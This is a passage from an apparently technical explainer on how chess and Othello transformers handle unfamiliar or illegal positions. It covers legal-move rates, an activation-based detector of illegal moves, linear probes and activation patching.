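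The researchers removed about 2.5 million of roughly 528 million training positions. In each removed position, a player had more pieces of one kind than at the start of the game, or two bishops on squares of the same colour, which can happen when a pawn promotes. The researchers then tested the network on the removed positions and other unfamiliar boards.

| Positions | Legal moves (%) | Same move as Stockfish (%) |
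|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test positions | 100 | 56.3 |
| Puzzles of the removed kinds | 99.6 | 67.7 |
| Extra pieces of one kind | 97.2 | 30.5 |
| Two bishops on one colour | 97.6 | 30.6 |
| Back-row pieces in a different starting order | 96.5 | 22.7 |
| 2 to 4 white rooks and 3 to 15 white knights | 90.2 | 2.0 |

All four illegal moves in the 1,000 puzzles involved a piece pinned to its own king. These moves followed the rules for how the pieces move but broke a condition that depends on the rest of the board. The network also played full games of Horde, a variant in which White has 36 pawns and no king, and 96% of its moves were legal.

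No real game can give White more than ten knights, so some of the boards in the last row are as unreachable as the edited Othello boards. On the boards with many knights, the network still moved legally nine times out of ten, so a transformer can learn a step from board to legal moves that works on positions well outside its training data. The network's ability to choose good moves carried over much less well, and it almost never agreed with Stockfish on these boards.

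Networks trained on move lists may not be as robust. Mészáros and colleagues gave their network the full board each time, so it could use all its layers to choose a move. Othello-GPT has only two or three layers left for this after computing most of the board from the move list.

### Sequences that break the rules

A sequence with an illegal move is even further from the training data, because no training game contains one. Cao and colleagues had the random-game version of Othello-GPT generate 1,000 games, sampling each move from its predicted probabilities. In 885 of these games, every move was legal.

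The reported cumulative probability of an illegal move rises to 7.1% by move 58, or roughly 0.13% per move. This is lower than the 11.5% of games that actually contained an illegal move, partly because the average at each move includes only games that are still legal. The 7.1% and 11.5% figures both come from sampling, which sometimes picks an unlikely move, so they are compatible with a top prediction that is almost never illegal.

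#### Detecting an illegal move

Cao and colleagues then tested whether they could tell from the network's activations that a move was illegal. They replaced one move between moves 10 and 34 of a real game and kept the rest. The new move was either legal or illegal for one of three reasons: the square was occupied, the move outflanked nothing for either player, or it would have been legal only for the opponent.

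Their detector needs no examples of illegal moves. It measures how far the activation at layer 6 travels from one move to the next:

$$d_t = \lVert z_t - z_{t-1} \rVert$$

Here $z_t$ is the activation in the column for move $t$. The detector compares each step's length with the usual length at that stage of the game, then compares the four steps starting at the suspect move to the four before it. Illegal moves tend to produce shorter steps than usual.

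The detector's AUROC is 0.68. This is the chance that it ranks a random illegal move as more suspicious than a random legal one, so guessing would score 0.5. With the best threshold, it catches 66% of illegal moves but also flags 32% of legal ones. Measuring the steps in the feature space of a sparse autoencoder raises the AUROC to 0.75, but this is the best result from eight autoencoders, so it may be slightly too high.

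The size of the change to the board is at most part of the reason illegal moves produce short steps. A legal move flips at least one disc, while an illegal one should flip none. If the detector were responding to this difference, moves onto occupied squares should be especially easy to spot, because they change nothing at all. But it scores only about 0.60 on these moves, compared with 0.76 on moves to empty squares that outflank nothing.

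A linear probe trained on examples of legal and illegal moves does much better, with an AUROC of 0.94, so the activations contain far more information about legality than the step length captures. The network must have had some of this information one move earlier, when it was predicting which moves would be legal. Nobody has shown that the network still uses it after an illegal move.

It is also unclear what the network should predict after an illegal move, because the rules define no next board. Its predictions can't be compared with a correct board, as they can after an unusual but legal move, so an odd prediction isn't evidence that either step failed. Cao and colleagues therefore test whether an illegal move leaves a trace, not whether the network predicts well after it.

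### Whether coherence after a substitution predicts robustness

The network's predictions stayed coherent after Baldwin's substitutions, which shows that the later layers can use a board from an unusual activation. This does not show that the network can also handle unusual games, because inserting the board bypasses the flip tracking that the earlier layers would otherwise do.

When Li and colleagues edited the championship network's stored board, its predictions changed, so the step from board to moves works at least to some extent. Yet the network rarely finished a legal game after several detours. Nonlinear probes mislabel about six squares per board even on familiar games, which suggests that the network has trouble with the first step, working out the board from the moves played. However, such probes can also miss information that the network has.

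Even if the random-game network handles unfamiliar games well, a substitution may still fail, because the network might be using shortcuts that never use the full board.

The earlier and later layers may also fail together on an unfamiliar game, even if each passes its own test. The earlier layers might store the right board in an unusual way, for example with some discs marked only weakly, while the later layers might handle any board but only in the usual format. A probe could still read the board correctly, and a substitution would hide the problem by replacing the weak signals with clear ones.

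Activation patching could find out which step is responsible if researchers used it to *repair* errors. Take a position where the championship network predicts an illegal move after a strange sequence. Overwrite its activation in the middle layers with one that encodes the correct board for that sequence:

| Prediction after inserting the correct board | Likely source of the error |
|---|---|
| Becomes legal | The network had worked out the wrong board or stored it badly |
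| Stays illegal | The step from board to moves, or a route that bypasses the board |

The same substitution in positions that the network already handles well would show how many errors the inserted vector causes by itself.

Building the vector from a probe would be difficult in this network because the available probes make so many mistakes. A researcher could instead use an activation from a real game. Some boards can be reached both through a line that good players choose and through a strange order of moves, so the researcher could copy the activation from the familiar game into the unfamiliar one. This would supply the correct board in the network's own format, and any improvement would show that the strange order had disrupted what the earlier layers computed.
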